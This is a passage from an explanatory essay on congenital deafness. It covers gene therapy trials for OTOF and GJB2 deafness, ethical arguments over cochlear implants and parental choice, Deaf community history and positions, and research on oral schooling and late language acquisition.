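| 45 dB or better | soft conversational speech | 9 | 8 |
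| 25 dB or better | whispers | 3 | 5 |

The target of 70 dB was modest, since a threshold at that level still counts as severe hearing loss on the scale that Olusanya and colleagues recommended. It is about the level at which a child no longer needs an implant, according to *Sound effects*, a commentary on the first twelve patients. Seven of the sixteen children who met the target at 24 weeks had not reached 45 dB. For children treated in both ears, Regeneron counted only the better ear, which gave them two chances to succeed. Nine of these ten children met the target, compared with seven of the ten treated in one ear. One child whose treatment failed received an implant in the same ear about eight months later.

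Side effects were mostly mild, most commonly ear infections and vomiting. Six of the 24 children had temporary balance problems such as dizziness. In an earlier experiment on monkeys, the operation caused lasting hearing damage in some animals, including some that had received only an inactive liquid, so the surgery itself carries a risk. No child in the trial developed cancer, but this class of virus might cause it, so Regeneron has agreed to follow at least 50 patients for ten years.

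The trial has not yet shown that treated children learn to speak better. The FDA's accelerated approval rests on an early measure that probably predicts the real benefit. Liang writes that Regeneron must follow at least 30 children for two years and measure their speech, language and quality of life, in a study due to end in April 2030. The results may be hard to interpret because seven of the first twenty children also had an implant in the other ear, and their progress in speech could come from either ear. Regeneron treated no adults, but the approval covers them because their untreated deafness follows the same course.

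Hearing also improved in other trials. *Comorbid Auditory and Visual Dysfunction*, a review of genetic treatments, describes a trial of a similar therapy by Jiang and colleagues (2026) in 42 people aged from under one to 32. Thirty-eight of them recovered some hearing. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, reports that the researchers found no serious side effects from the treatment. *Treating Hearing Loss*, a review of three earlier trials with 21 patients, reports an average gain of 52 dB, but outcomes ranged from normal hearing to severe hearing loss. It also lists a comparison with cochlear implants among the studies still to be done.

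Few families will face this choice. Of the 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year, about 50 have OTOF deafness. The FDA estimates that OTOF accounts for 2 to 8 per cent of inherited deafness without other symptoms. Inherited causes account for about half of all deafness present at birth, so OTOF accounts for at most about 4 per cent of congenital cases.

### Ears that already have an implant

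The approval excludes any ear that already has a cochlear implant, but a child with one implant can still receive the therapy in the other ear. The therapy needs living hair cells. Inserting an implant's electrodes damages these cells and can cause scarring and bone growth, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *First FDA-Approved Gene Therapy for Congenital Deafness Paves New Treatment Pathways*.

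The damage may not be inevitable. *Preservation of Distortion Product Otoacoustic Emission After Cochlear Implantation in Children* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes children with OTOF deafness whose outer hair cells still emitted sound after the operation. This does not establish whether enough inner hair cells survive for the therapy to work, and Regeneron did not test the therapy in implanted ears.

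The order of treatment matters because a child can still get an implant if gene therapy fails, while an implant probably rules out gene therapy in that ear. This gives parents of a baby with OTOF deafness a reason to try gene therapy first. But Kim and colleagues point out that early implantation has well-established benefits, while researchers know much less about how gene therapy affects speech and language.

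### Trials for GJB2 deafness

Faults in the GJB2 gene are the most common genetic cause of deafness without other symptoms. The French company Sensorion (2026) estimates that they cause about a quarter of recessive cases, in which a child inherits a faulty copy from each parent. The gene codes for connexin 26, a protein that forms channels between the cells supporting the hair cells. Repairing GJB2 may be harder than repairing OTOF because, according to *Sound effects*, cells in the cochlea degenerate in GJB2 deafness but can remain intact into adulthood in OTOF deafness.

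Skylark Bio, an American company, is running what it describes as the first trial of a gene therapy for GJB2 deafness. By November 2026 it had treated four children aged two to seven, each in one ear, and an independent safety board had cleared it to start treating children aged nine months to two years. It expects to present its first results in 2027, so there is no public evidence yet that the treatment improves anyone's hearing. Sensorion received permission for a GJB2 trial in France in August 2026 and hopes to treat its first patient by early 2027. It gave up its OTOF therapy in June to concentrate on GJB2.

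These trials complicate the decision for parents of babies born with GJB2 deafness now. Skylark's trial excludes anyone with implants in both ears, according to a gene therapy database run by SCGE, an American research consortium. Implanting both ears may therefore rule out a future therapy, but waiting for one means missing the years when an implant works best. Some parents might implant one ear and save the other, though their child would then have more trouble locating sounds and following speech in noise than with two implants. A doctor can reasonably advise against giving up a proven treatment for one that nobody has yet shown to work.

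### The case for treating the child

The medical case begins with the child's welfare. Nearly all deaf children have hearing parents, and even parents who start learning to sign on the day of the diagnosis will be beginners while their child is acquiring a first language. Relatives, neighbours, most schools and almost all employers use speech. Hearing children also learn a great deal by overhearing conversations, at the dinner table or in the back of a car. If a low-risk operation can give a deaf child some access to this speech, her parents have a strong reason to agree to it.

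Parents also have to decide soon, because a child born deaf will have lost most of the benefit of an implant by sixteen. Some critics of implants want to wait until the child can have a say, as doctors often prefer to do when a treatment is not urgent, but parents who wait that long have in practice refused the implant. Surgeons who correct children's eyes face a similar problem, because some of those operations also work only in early childhood.

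Someone else must therefore consent for the baby, and supporters of implants think it should be the parents, who know the child and will have to see the therapy through. The implant surgeon Thomas Balkany and his colleagues defended this view in 1996 against Deaf critics who thought hearing parents were poorly placed to decide. But parental authority gives Deaf parents as much right to refuse an implant as it gives hearing parents to accept one.

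Supporters of implants also point to public cost. In 1998 the deaf law professor Bonnie Poitras Tucker asked whether people who decline a treatment for deafness can expect others to keep paying for interpreters and other accommodations. She called the result an "elective disability". In the United States an implant costs $30,000 to $50,000 before rehabilitation, but can cost less in the long run than special schooling and lost earnings. Neve and colleagues (2021) found that such savings offset the direct healthcare costs in the Netherlands.

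That is a good reason for governments to pay for implants, but a poor reason to withdraw interpreters from people who do not have one. Most Deaf adults who were born deaf would gain little from an implant now, and as babies they had no say in whether they received one. An implant also does not remove the need for support. Lantos reports that many implanted children still attend classes for deaf pupils or receive special services in ordinary ones.

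### Does an implant open a child's future?

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made the argument that deals most directly with the child's inability to choose. In a 1980 essay, he argued that children have a "right to an open future", made up of rights that they cannot use yet but that adults can violate in advance. A two-month-old baby cannot yet walk down the pavement, for example, but someone who cut off the baby's legs would already have violated the baby's right to do so. Feinberg's main concern was upbringing. He discussed Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school early, and objected to an education that would fit a child for only one way of life. He thought parents could raise a child in their own religion, as long as the child reached adulthood able to leave it.

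Hladek (2002), in *Cochlear implants, the deaf culture, and ethics*, considers the charge that implanting deaf babies amounts to ethnocide, the destruction of a culture, and concludes that implants are justified because they give the child the potential of an open future. Davis (1997) compares deaf children with Amish or strictly Orthodox Jewish children, who also grow up in small communities but can change their minds as adults, as many do. A deaf adult who has never heard speech cannot decide at twenty to become a fluent listener, whereas an implanted adult can stop wearing the processor and live among signers.

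This asymmetry holds only if the implanted child has also learned to sign, and many deaf pupils learn through speech alone. A young woman who grew up that way and wants to join Deaf life at twenty will be a beginner in its language and may never sign as well as someone who started at two, so the implant gave her one future at the expense of another. If it also worked poorly, she may not be at ease in either language. Feinberg's argument therefore supports an implant with signing much better than an implant without it.

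It is also hard to say which options count. Every upbringing closes some, if only because parents choose where to live, so a right to an open future can cover only the important ones. Hearing parents may think of music and a wide choice of jobs, and Deaf parents of complete ease in a community where everyone signs. Weighing these options requires a view of what makes a life go well, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. The medical side has numbers in its favour, as Susanna Hull did when she argued for speech at Milan.

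### Are parents obliged to agree?

Some philosophers argue that these reasons give parents a duty to choose an implant. Freiman (2018) compares the decision to a choice between two schools that are alike except that one prepares children better for college and work. If nothing else were at stake, parents would be wrong to pick the worse school, and by the same reasoning they would be wrong to refuse an implant that would leave their deaf child better off. Savulescu and Kahane (2011) hold that deafness makes a life worse even apart from prejudice, and Savulescu has been willing to call refusing an implant a form of neglect.

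The comparison with choosing a school is weakest in its assumption that nothing else is at stake. An implant requires an operation with a variable result, whereas parents know roughly what each school will provide. An implant also does much less for the child of a Deaf couple who sign fluently than for a child whose parents cannot sign, because she will have a full language at home from birth and a community to grow up in. It may still help her outside the family.

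A legally enforceable duty is harder still to defend. Courts order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds, because the child may otherwise die and a single procedure removes the danger. An implant brings little benefit without years of tuning and therapy at home. A court could order the operation, but it could hardly make unwilling parents do the rest, and the child might end up with the risks of surgery and few of the gains. The bioethicist Lynn Gillam (2016) describes a "zone of parental discretion", in which parents may make a less than ideal choice so long as it does not seriously harm the child. Refusing an implant falls within this zone if the parents give the child a sign language from the start, but not if they provide no accessible language.

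Most hearing parents who cannot sign fluently therefore have a strong reason to accept an implant for their deaf child, and some may have a duty to. The reason is weaker for parents who already sign, and it does not justify compulsory surgery in either case.

### Benefits that depend on society

Much of an implant's benefit comes from avoiding barriers that other people could lower, and those barriers do not show that deafness is bad in itself. Some Deaf people compare giving a child an implant to changing her skin colour to spare her racism, which few would recommend even if it worked.

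Parents, though, have to choose for a child who will grow up in society as it is. No reform will teach most of their neighbours to sign during her childhood. This is as much because few people are deaf as because of prejudice. Parents can accept an implant for this reason without believing that deafness is a misfortune, and they can keep campaigning for captions and interpreters.

Hearing would still have other benefits in a society that fully accommodated deaf people. Savulescu and Kahane give the example of a deaf person who fails to hear an approaching tiger. Flashing alarms can replace a doorbell or a smoke detector, but not a shout from behind or the sound of a car round a corner. Music is another benefit, though people who have never heard it may not miss it.

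Implants provide these benefits less well than they provide access to speech. They work best for one voice in a quiet room, where hearing would be unnecessary if the other person signed, and worst for music and locating sounds. The case for implanting a child with current devices depends mostly on the people around her speaking. If gene therapy gives children lasting, near-normal hearing, more of the case for it will hold whether the people around them speak or sign.

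## The Deaf position: a language community, not a group of patients

Many Deaf adults live mainly among people who sign, whereas supporters of implants base their case on the fact that most people around a deaf child will speak. These adults met their friends, and often their spouses, through deaf schools, and they see their language as something to pass on. They defended it publicly long before surgeons could offer them any treatment, and their later objections to implants grew out of that defence.

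### How signing survived the oral schools

Deaf Americans held their first national convention in Cincinnati in August 1880 and founded the National Association of the Deaf. The delegates went home more than a week before the Milan congress opened, although *Standing Our Ground* (2026), the association's statement on gene therapy, describes the founding as a response to that congress. They had domestic reasons to organize, because oral schools had been opening in the United States since 1867.

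The Association's leaders came to fear that children taught only through speech would grow up without ever seeing a good signer. Sign languages have no widely used written form, so from 1910 the Association raised money to film the most admired signers of the day. Its former president George Veditz made the best-known film, *Preservation of the Sign Language*, in 1913. In it, he warns of "false prophets" who tell the public that American methods of teaching deaf children are wrong, and he asks deaf people to guard their signs as the noblest gift God has given them. Veditz loved signs for their own sake, whereas Edward Miner Gallaudet had defended them at Milan mainly as a better way of teaching pupils.

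Children went on signing in the dormitories and playgrounds of schools that taught in speech. Many southern states ran separate schools for Black deaf children, and these often kept signs in the classroom after the white schools had switched to speech, partly because officials gave them less attention. The Association did little for these pupils when they grew up, and it barred Black members from 1925 to 1965.

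After leaving school, signers found one another at deaf clubs, which most large American cities had by the mid-twentieth century. Members came on Saturday nights to play cards, watch films and find out who was hiring, since none of them could use a telephone. The National Fraternal Society of the Deaf, which deaf men founded in 1901, sold life insurance to people whom ordinary insurers refused or overcharged. The clubs shrank once text telephones, captioned television and video calls let signers keep in touch from home.

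### Deaf President Now

Gallaudet University had never had a deaf president when its board chose a new president on 6 March 1988. Two of the three finalists were deaf. The board picked the third, Elisabeth Zinser, a hearing administrator from North Carolina who did not know sign language. The next morning, students blocked the gates and shut the campus, and many staff and former students joined them.

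They demanded that Zinser resign in favour of a deaf president, that Jane Spilman leave the board she chaired, that deaf people hold a majority of the board's 21 seats (they then held four), and that the university not punish anyone for protesting. Zinser resigned on 10 March, and about 2,500 people marched to the Capitol the next day. On 13 March the board agreed to all four demands. It appointed I. King Jordan, one of the deaf finalists, as president. Philip Bravin, a deaf trustee, replaced Spilman as chair.

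Jordan could hear until a motorcycle accident at 21, and he learned to sign as an adult. The students accepted him, so they cannot have been insisting on a president who grew up in Deaf culture. They wanted deaf people to have authority over the institutions that serve them, and someone who regards deafness as a misfortune could have supported all their demands.

### Audism and Deaf gain

In the 1970s, the deaf scholar Tom Humphries had coined the word "audism" for what the students were fighting, the belief that people are superior if they can hear or can behave as hearing people do. He applied it to deaf people as well, such as those who looked down on others for speaking badly. Harlan Lane, a hearing psychologist who wrote a history of deaf people, later extended the word to the schools, clinics and agencies through which hearing people controlled deaf people's lives.

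Humphries's original meaning of "audism" is the more useful one because it concerns a judgement about people. An employer who assumes that a deaf applicant must be slow is an audist, even if he means well, but a surgeon can think that hearing is useful without being one. Writers who call anyone who favours implants an audist lose this distinction and the chance to persuade such surgeons.

H-Dirksen Bauman and Joseph Murray, who both taught at Gallaudet University, proposed "Deaf gain" in 2009 as a counterpart to "hearing loss". They took the idea from the artist Aaron Williamson, who wondered why every doctor had told him he was losing his hearing and none had told him he was gaining his deafness. Some of the gains they had in mind are for deaf people, such as noticing movement better in their peripheral vision, and others are for everyone. Linguists learned from sign languages that language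 does not depend on speech, and the university's *Human Diversity & Our Shared Future* gives the example of DeafSpace, a way of designing buildings around sight that the university believes works better for everyone.

Deaf gain is a good answer to people who think deaf lives contribute nothing. It is less useful to someone deciding about a particular baby, because a benefit to linguistics or architecture is not a benefit to her. A person also doesn't have to be deaf to have the largest gain, a sign language from birth, since hearing children of deaf parents get one too. For a deaf child of hearing parents, though, deafness is usually the only thing that would bring her into a signing community.

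### The case against implanting children

Lane chaired the task force that wrote the National Association of the Deaf's *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991). The FDA had approved implants for children the previous June, after the manufacturer submitted data on 200 children. The Association asked the FDA to withdraw its approval and asked hospitals not to implant children who had lost their hearing early in life.

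The task force argued first that the implants had no proven benefit for such children. It saw no evidence that children with implants understood speech materially better, learned more English or did better at school, and nobody had studied how they fared as they grew up. This was a fair reading of the early results. Karen Kirk, an implant specialist, recalled them on a conference call run by the CDC, a US public health agency, and transcribed in *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention* (2001). The first children to receive implants were usually over five, she said, and they picked up the rhythm of speech and some vowels but understood very little by listening alone. She also described great improvements since then, so this objection is now much weaker.

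The Association's complaint about procedure has held up better. The FDA formally consulted surgeons, scientists, manufacturers and parents but no organization of deaf people, even though the task force expected most of the implanted children to rely on signing for much of their lives.

Lane and his colleagues also argued that deaf adults overwhelmingly declined implants when they could have them, and that deaf children would grow up to be like these adults. But adults who were born deaf gain little from an implant, so their refusal is weak evidence of what they would have wanted at age two, when an implant might have worked.

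The task force considered one further reason more fundamental. It held that Deaf people are a linguistic and cultural minority, and that perhaps most Americans would refuse to alter a child biologically to make her part of the majority, even if this would ease the burdens of minority life. Lane developed the argument in 1997 with Michael Grodin, a physician and ethicist. They conceded that implant programmes do not intend to destroy Deaf culture, in a passage quoted by the law professor Alicia Ouellette in *Hearing the Deaf* (2011). But they appealed to United Nations agreements on genocide and on minorities, which they took to express a common interest in keeping minority languages alive. Their claim is more careful than other critics' charge of cultural genocide, since genocide in law requires an intention to destroy a group.

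The comparison with other minorities works best for a child who already belongs to one. A deaf baby with hearing parents has no signing relatives and knows no signs. The task force answered that many implanted children, perhaps most, would join the Deaf community anyway or had already joined it. This was plausible while implants gave so little hearing. As implants improve, more children can rely on speech, and it becomes harder to argue that a deaf baby is bound to end up in the minority. The cultural argument therefore depended more on the medical argument than Lane and his colleagues acknowledged.

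### The Association's change of position

In October 2000 the Association's board approved a new statement, which the CDC transcript reproduces in full. In it, the Association no longer asked the FDA or hospitals to stop anything, and it dropped its argument about changing a child from minority to majority. It recognized parents' right to make an informed choice, said it respected their choice to use implants, and welcomed members regardless of the technology they used.

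Much of the old criticism remained, in milder words. The Association still thought that the media and the medical profession exaggerated the burdens of deafness, and wrote that doctors may know the inner ear but are "not experts regarding the inner lives of deaf children and adults". It wanted parents to meet successful deaf adults, with and without implants, before deciding. Hearing parents often know almost nothing about deafness when their child is diagnosed, as *Children with cochlear implants* also observed, and a hospital can easily become their only source of advice.

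The Association described the implant as a tool and insisted that a child who has one is still deaf. It advised families to go on signing, because a newly implanted child cannot understand speech by listening. It also held that parents of children born deaf "presently have a reasonable basis" for declining an implant. The word "presently" limited that judgement to the technology of the time, which has since improved.

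This is still the National Association of the Deaf's statement on implants, as far as its public pages show, and in late 2025 the Association was still directing parents and doctors to it. Its more recent campaign is about language. *Implications of Language Deprivation*, a 2023 statement from the Association, asserts every deaf child's right to a full language from birth and does not mention implants. In an open letter to professionals, the Association calls the choice between speech and sign a false dichotomy. A hospital could follow both documents and implant every eligible child, as long as it also helped the families to sign.

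### Deaf people who choose implants

Deaf opinion was never uniform, even when the Association opposed implants for children. According to the National Deaf Life Museum, deaf people have generally welcomed implants for those who lose their hearing later in life but have disagreed about implants for children. Similarly, the Canadian Association of the Deaf does not contest adults' decisions but raises ethical questions about surgery on young children.

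Some Deaf parents have changed their minds about implants. The documentary *Sound and Fury* (2000) followed two brothers, one deaf and one hearing, as their families argued about implants. The deaf brother and his wife decided against one for their daughter Heather. The family later chose implants for Heather, for another deaf child and, as Ouellette reports, for adults in the family.

A 2002 court case in Michigan showed what Deaf people could still agree on. Lee Larson, a Deaf single mother, had two deaf sons aged two and three who used ASL at home. Their school taught only through speech, and its staff urged her to get the boys cochlear implants. She looked into it and declined. She thought the boys could decide for themselves when they were older. After a friend abused the boys while looking after them, a court placed them in temporary foster care with people who did not sign. The boys'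 court-appointed guardian then asked the judge to order implants for both, and the state prosecutor backed him.

The state's expert testified that without implants the language areas of the boys' brains would not develop fully. The Michigan Deaf Association answered that the brain needs language, which the boys were getting in ASL. The judge had "no doubt" that implants would be in the boys' interest, but she refused to order them because parents have the right to make such decisions except in an emergency. Some of the activists who packed her courtroom opposed all implants and others did not. One of their advocates said the case was about parents' rights, not whether anyone agreed with the operation. The same principle protects a Deaf couple who choose an implant for their child when other Deaf people object.

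### Responses to gene therapy

Gene therapy has reopened the argument. On 7 May 2026, two weeks after the FDA approved the first gene therapy for hearing loss, the National Association of the Deaf published *Standing Our Ground*, which takes a harder line than the association now takes on cochlear implants. The association accepts gene therapy for serious and life-threatening conditions but "firmly opposes its use to alter hearing status or eliminate Deaf identity".

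| | Implants, 1991 | Implants, 2000 | Gene therapy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of deaf children | Hospitals should refuse it for those deafened early | Parents may choose or decline it | Opposed if the aim is to change hearing |
| Main reason | No proven benefit; Deaf people are a minority | An implant is a tool and the child is still deaf | Deafness is a form of human diversity |
| What should happen | The FDA should withdraw approval | Researchers independent of manufacturers should study long-term results | Deaf leaders should take part in all research; money should go to access |

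The Association still calls informed choice essential and, unlike in 1991, does not ask the FDA to reverse its approval. The treatment seems to have no purpose except to alter hearing status, so in practice the Association supports a parent's right to choose something it opposes. Its position probably differs from the one it took in 2000 partly because a child with an implant is deaf again when she takes off the processor, while a child whose treatment succeeds completely is not deaf and has no particular reason to learn to sign.

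Gallaudet's think tank on gene editing responded the day after the approval and left more room for disagreement. Gallaudet University declared that Deaf communities "are not problems waiting to be solved", but it also expected that some Deaf families would want the treatment while others would feel grief or resistance, and called all these responses legitimate. British organizations had divided similarly in 2024, after newspapers reported that a trial had restored a toddler's hearing. The British Deaf Association, which represents Deaf adults, wanted a comprehensive discussion before anyone approved such treatment for widespread use, according to Limping Chicken's *BDA and Rose Ayling-Ellis respond to gene therapy 'cure'* (2024). The National Deaf Children's Society, which works for families, most of whose parents can hear, recognized families' right to use it in *Medical advancements in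 genetics and interventions to prevent or reduce hearing loss* (2024).

The approved treatment could hardly endanger Deaf culture by itself, since it suits so few babies. A successful treatment for GJB2 deafness, which is much more common, could do so, and treatments for other causes might follow.

### Sparrow's argument about public money

Twenty years before the first approval, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2005), in *Defending Deaf Culture*, asked what would happen if a "bionic ear" could give any deaf child perfect hearing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

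1. Deaf people form a minority culture, with their own languages, schools, clubs and sporting competitions.
2. This culture lasts only if deaf children of hearing parents keep joining it.
3. Nearly all hearing parents would choose the bionic ear, and they would be entitled to.
4. The invention would therefore destroy Deaf culture in the long run.
5. The government of a multicultural society should avoid taking sides between its cultures, above all when the survival of one is at stake.
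6. It should therefore not pay for research into such a device for children born deaf.

The third step follows from Sparrow's account of what a culture is for. On what he calls the liberal view, a culture is valuable because it gives people a range of lives to choose from, and anyone can compare two cultures by counting the options. By that measure the larger culture is better, and a Deaf parent who refuses the bionic ear wrongs her child. On what he calls the communitarian view, people can judge options only by values they already have. A Deaf mother may think that full membership of a signing community is worth more than a thousand jobs that depend on hearing. A hearing mother will think the opposite, and no neutral judge can settle the matter. Sparrow therefore leaves the decision to each child's parents.

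Sparrow does not think hearing parents' wishes should settle how research money is spent. He argues that they have a strong claim against the state taking away an existing treatment, but a weaker claim that it should develop a new one. A bionic ear would end Deaf culture, while hearing culture would lose nothing if the device were never invented. Sparrow accepts that other considerations might outweigh this argument, and that there would be little reason to oppose the device once it existed. By his reasoning, it is too late to object to the use of the approved gene therapy, but his objection could still apply to public funding for GJB2 research.

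Sparrow notes that some Deaf adults would not want to hear even if they could, and he thinks their reasons should apply equally to children. But a forty-year-old woman who refuses a cochlear implant is protecting a marriage, friendships and a language she has used all her life, and a newborn has none of these yet. The woman's reasons apply to some extent to a newborn with Deaf parents, who will soon have a language and friendships of her own, but much less to a baby whose parents cannot sign.

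### Levy's replies

The philosopher Neil Levy focuses on deaf children born to hearing parents. In almost every other culture, parents keep the culture going by passing on their way of life. In *Must Publicly Funded Research Be Culturally Neutral?*, Levy (2007) points out that Deaf culture depends on children who leave their parents' culture to join it. He holds that parents have a better claim than anyone else to decide which culture a child grows up in, so the wishes of hearing parents outweigh the community's wish to survive. In support, he writes that only 10 per cent of deafness is inherited. The true figure is much higher, but his argument depends on the share of deaf children who have a deaf parent, which is below 10 per cent.

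He also argues against Sparrow that if parents may choose their child's culture, hearing parents may do so too, and that a state that withholds research money denies them the means. Sparrow can answer that failing to help is not the same as interfering. But a government that refuses to fund a treatment because it would shrink Deaf culture takes a side in the dispute, just as it does when it funds one, so the state cannot be neutral in the way Sparrow wants. Sparrow's argument gives the state a good reason to spend generously on sign language and to involve Deaf people in its decisions about research, but not a sufficient reason to abandon the research.

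Levy also challenged the cultural view itself, whose defenders usually claim both that deafness is not a disability and that Deaf culture is valuable enough to protect. Levy argued that in practice the two claims are incompatible, because the disadvantages of deafness are serious and the only measures that could remove them would also end Deaf culture. If all hearing people signed, for example, deaf people would no longer need their own clubs, schools and community.

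This is a difficulty for anyone who wants every disadvantage gone and the community unchanged, but less so for people who want more captions, interpreters and signing neighbours than they have now, which is what Deaf organizations usually ask for. Other minorities face something similar. Prejudice has helped hold many of them together, but nobody concludes that they should stop opposing it or that their culture has no value of its own.

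### Martha's Vineyard

One American community came close to removing the barriers. From the late seventeenth century until the middle of the twentieth, an inherited form of deafness was unusually common on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts. In the nineteenth century about one islander in 155 was born deaf, compared with about one American in 5,700, and in the town of Chilmark the figure was around one in 25. In *Everyone Here Spoke Sign Language* (1985), the anthropologist Nora Ellen Groce describes how hearing people in the affected towns learned to sign as children and used signs with one another even when no deaf person was present, for example between fishing boats too far apart for shouting.

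According to Ouellette's summary of the book, deaf islanders did as well as their neighbours at work and in social life, and other islanders did not think of them as a separate group. This is the best evidence that much of the disadvantage of deafness is social. It also weakens Levy's inference from Deaf people's poor results on socioeconomic measures today, since deaf islanders could not hear either and did not do badly.

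The evidence has limits. Groce began her research after the last of the island's hereditary deaf people had died, so she relied heavily on the memories of elderly hearing neighbours, who may have remembered the arrangement as happier than deaf people found it. Deaf children did better at school than hearing children, but many of them had attended the school for the deaf in Hartford at public expense and had more years of education than their neighbours. The islanders mostly fished and farmed, and deaf people might have fared worse in an economy that depended on telephones and meetings.

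Signing also did not remove every disadvantage. A deaf fisherman could talk to the next boat on a clear day, but he could not hear a warning through fog. The National Association of the Deaf goes further than the island's history supports when it describes the challenges of being Deaf as societal and "not biological". Still, the islanders showed that people can converse without hearing, and conversation is most of what people need hearing for.

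The island also gives Levy some support. Its people had no separate Deaf community of the kind that formed around mainland schools and clubs, so deaf islanders had equality without a Deaf culture in Sparrow's sense. But their sign language thrived while hearing people used it, and died out only after deaf islanders had married people from elsewhere and fewer deaf children were born. Someone who mainly values signing and easy company with other signers would have had both in Chilmark, but someone who values a people with its own history, schools and politics would have had to move to Hartford.

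The islanders learned to sign because nearly every family in some towns had a deaf relative or neighbour. Deafness is so rare in most places that few hearing people will ever have such a reason, and a law cannot create one. Parents can recreate some of the island's conditions on a small scale if they learn to sign and live near a school that teaches in sign. Their deaf child then has a few dozen people to talk to without effort, but still faces the old barriers in local shops.

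## Did keeping sign language from deaf children help them?

Deaf people could see that signing served them well in their clubs and dormitories, but the oralists' claim was about schooling. The Milan resolutions of 1880 held that speech gave deaf children a better command of language than signs did, and that signs harmed speech and lip-reading. In 1964 the British government set up a committee to consider "the place, if any" of finger-spelling and signing in deaf education. The committee's 1968 report, known as the Lewis Report, pointed to a lack of research and mainly recommended more of it. Gregory's *Deaf studies, research and the education of deaf pupils* recounts that the main organization of deaf people in Britain was disappointed and thought the committee had given little weight to what deaf people said about their own schooling.

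### What the oral schools achieved

The psychologist Reuben Conrad and his group at Oxford produced the first thorough British figures. In *The Deaf Schoolchild* (1979), he reported on 359 pupils aged 15 to 16½, who made up most of one year's deaf and partially hearing school leavers. Most had grown up when oral teaching was at its height in Britain. He chose a reading test that deaf schools had not used, so no pupil could have practised it.

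Half the leavers read no better than an average nine-year-old. *Reading and Deaf Children* (Gregory and Watson, 2018) reports that almost half of Conrad's pupils with hearing losses above 86 dB, and about a quarter of the others, had no reading comprehension, meaning that they scored below the lowest level the test could measure. A later study found that the leavers' reading did not improve after they left school, according to the University of Bristol's *Reading Results so far*.

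The leavers also read lips no better than hearing pupils who had never been taught to. Lip-reading is largely guesswork, and the hearing pupils could guess from a thorough knowledge of English. The deaf pupils' years of practice may only have made up for their weaker English. Conrad also asked teachers to rate their pupils' speech. They found much of the profoundly deaf pupils' speech hard or impossible to understand, and strangers would probably have understood less.

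These results show that the oral schools failed to give most pupils what the Milan congress had promised. But Conrad had no comparable group of pupils who had learned through sign, so the results do not show that signs would have done better. Poor teaching of reading could also explain part of the result. Gregory and Watson point out that teachers in the 1960s were so occupied with speech that the 1970 international congress on deaf education had no paper on teaching deaf children to read.

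David Wood and his colleagues at Nottingham asked deaf and hearing children of the same reading age to choose the missing word in a sentence. The deaf children were more likely to choose a word that looked or sounded like the right one, or had a similar meaning. The researchers also watched children read aloud to their teachers, who kept stopping the deaf children to correct or explain a word. The deaf children read too slowly to follow the story. They were trying to learn English by reading it, whereas hearing six-year-olds already speak the language when they learn to read.

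### Learning a first language late

Oral teachers assumed that a child who failed at speech could learn to sign later with little loss. Scientists, however, had long suspected that language has to be learned early. In 1806 Jean Itard, the physician at the Paris school for deaf children, gave up trying to teach French to Victor, a boy of about twelve who had grown up without human company. Itard concluded that adolescence was too late to learn a language, though he never tried signs. But children like Victor have lacked food and affection as well as language, so nobody can tell which of these caused the harm.

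Deaf people provide a much better test. In *Early Language Acquisition and Adult Language Ability*, Mayberry (2010) observes that deaf signers are the only group in which researchers find people who acquired almost no language as children despite being healthy and lovingly cared for. Rachel Mayberry, a language specialist, spent two decades comparing such people with others who had been exposed to a language at the usual age.

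Mayberry's most telling experiment, described in *First Language Acquisition After Childhood Differs From Second-Language Acquisition* (1993), involved 36 deaf adults in four groups of nine. All had used ASL for at least twenty years, and the average age in each group was about fifty. Three groups were born deaf and were first exposed to ASL at different ages. The fourth group grew up hearing and speaking English, lost their hearing in late childhood through illnesses such as meningitis, and then learned ASL among deaf children.

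Each person watched ASL sentences of 12 to 15 signs on video and repeated them. A signer can't copy a sentence that long by rote and has to understand it to repeat it. Mayberry measured how many phrases each person reproduced in the right form and order.

| Group | Early language | Age when they met ASL | Phrases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native signers | ASL | 0–3 | 71% |
| Childhood learners | little | 5–8 | 53% |
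| Late learners, first language | little | 9–13 | 47% |
| Late learners, second language | spoken English | 9–15 | 69% |

The two groups of late learners began learning ASL at about the same age, but those who already knew English did nearly as well as native signers. Those with no early language did worse and made a different kind of mistake. A signer who has understood a sentence may replace a sign with one of similar meaning, such as "younger brother" for "older brother". Other mistakes confuse signs of similar form. In an earlier experiment, one person changed "turkey and potato" to "turkey sleep potato", because the signs for "and" and "sleep" differ only in their location. The late learners with no early language made about as many mistakes of form as of meaning. They signed as fast as everyone else, so their mistakes did not come from difficulty in making the signs.

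Most of these nine first attended schools that did not use signs, then moved to a signing school because their speech was not good enough for lessons. Their cases are therefore direct evidence of what oral schooling could do to a child who did not succeed in it.

The comparison has one weakness. The group with early English had also been able to hear for at least eight years, so early sound might have helped them, rather than early language. Mayberry and Elizabeth Lock dealt with this by testing English instead of ASL. They asked four groups of adults whether written English sentences were grammatical:

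- hearing people who had grown up with English
- hearing immigrants to Canada who had learned another spoken language first
- people born deaf who had signed from birth and learned English at school
- people born deaf who had reached school with little or no language

The deaf people who had signed from birth had never heard English, yet they did about as well as the immigrants, and both groups came close to native speakers. The deaf people who had started school without a language did much worse. They also did badly when they only had to match a sentence to a picture, though their non-verbal intelligence was normal. In *Linguistic ability and early language exposure*, Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002) concluded from the ASL and English results that learning a signed or spoken language early prepares a person to learn another of either kind later.

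This is evidence against Bell's view that deaf children taught in signs would never be comfortable in English. It also partly supports his side, because spoken English was as good a foundation as ASL for the people who could hear it. Keeping signs from a deaf child did no such harm if she really acquired speech. But nobody knew in advance which children would, and by the time a school gave up on a child's speech, the best years for learning any language had passed.

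Other researchers have found the same decline with starting age. In *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012) tested how well deaf users of British Sign Language could judge the grammar of its sentences. Up to a starting age of about eight, those who had started later were less accurate, even after allowing for intelligence and English reading. Beyond that age, accuracy no longer fell with starting age, perhaps because many late starters had already learned some English and it is hard to say which language was their first.

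Keeping sign language from deaf children did real but not total damage. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* describes Elissa Newport's study of thirty adults who had signed every day for at least thirty years. All of them understood basic word order almost perfectly, but those who started after age twelve left out or misused the smaller grammatical parts of signs. *Effects of Age-of-Acquisition on Proficiency in Polish Sign Language* reports that late learners participate fully in their communities, and warns against calling their signing disordered.

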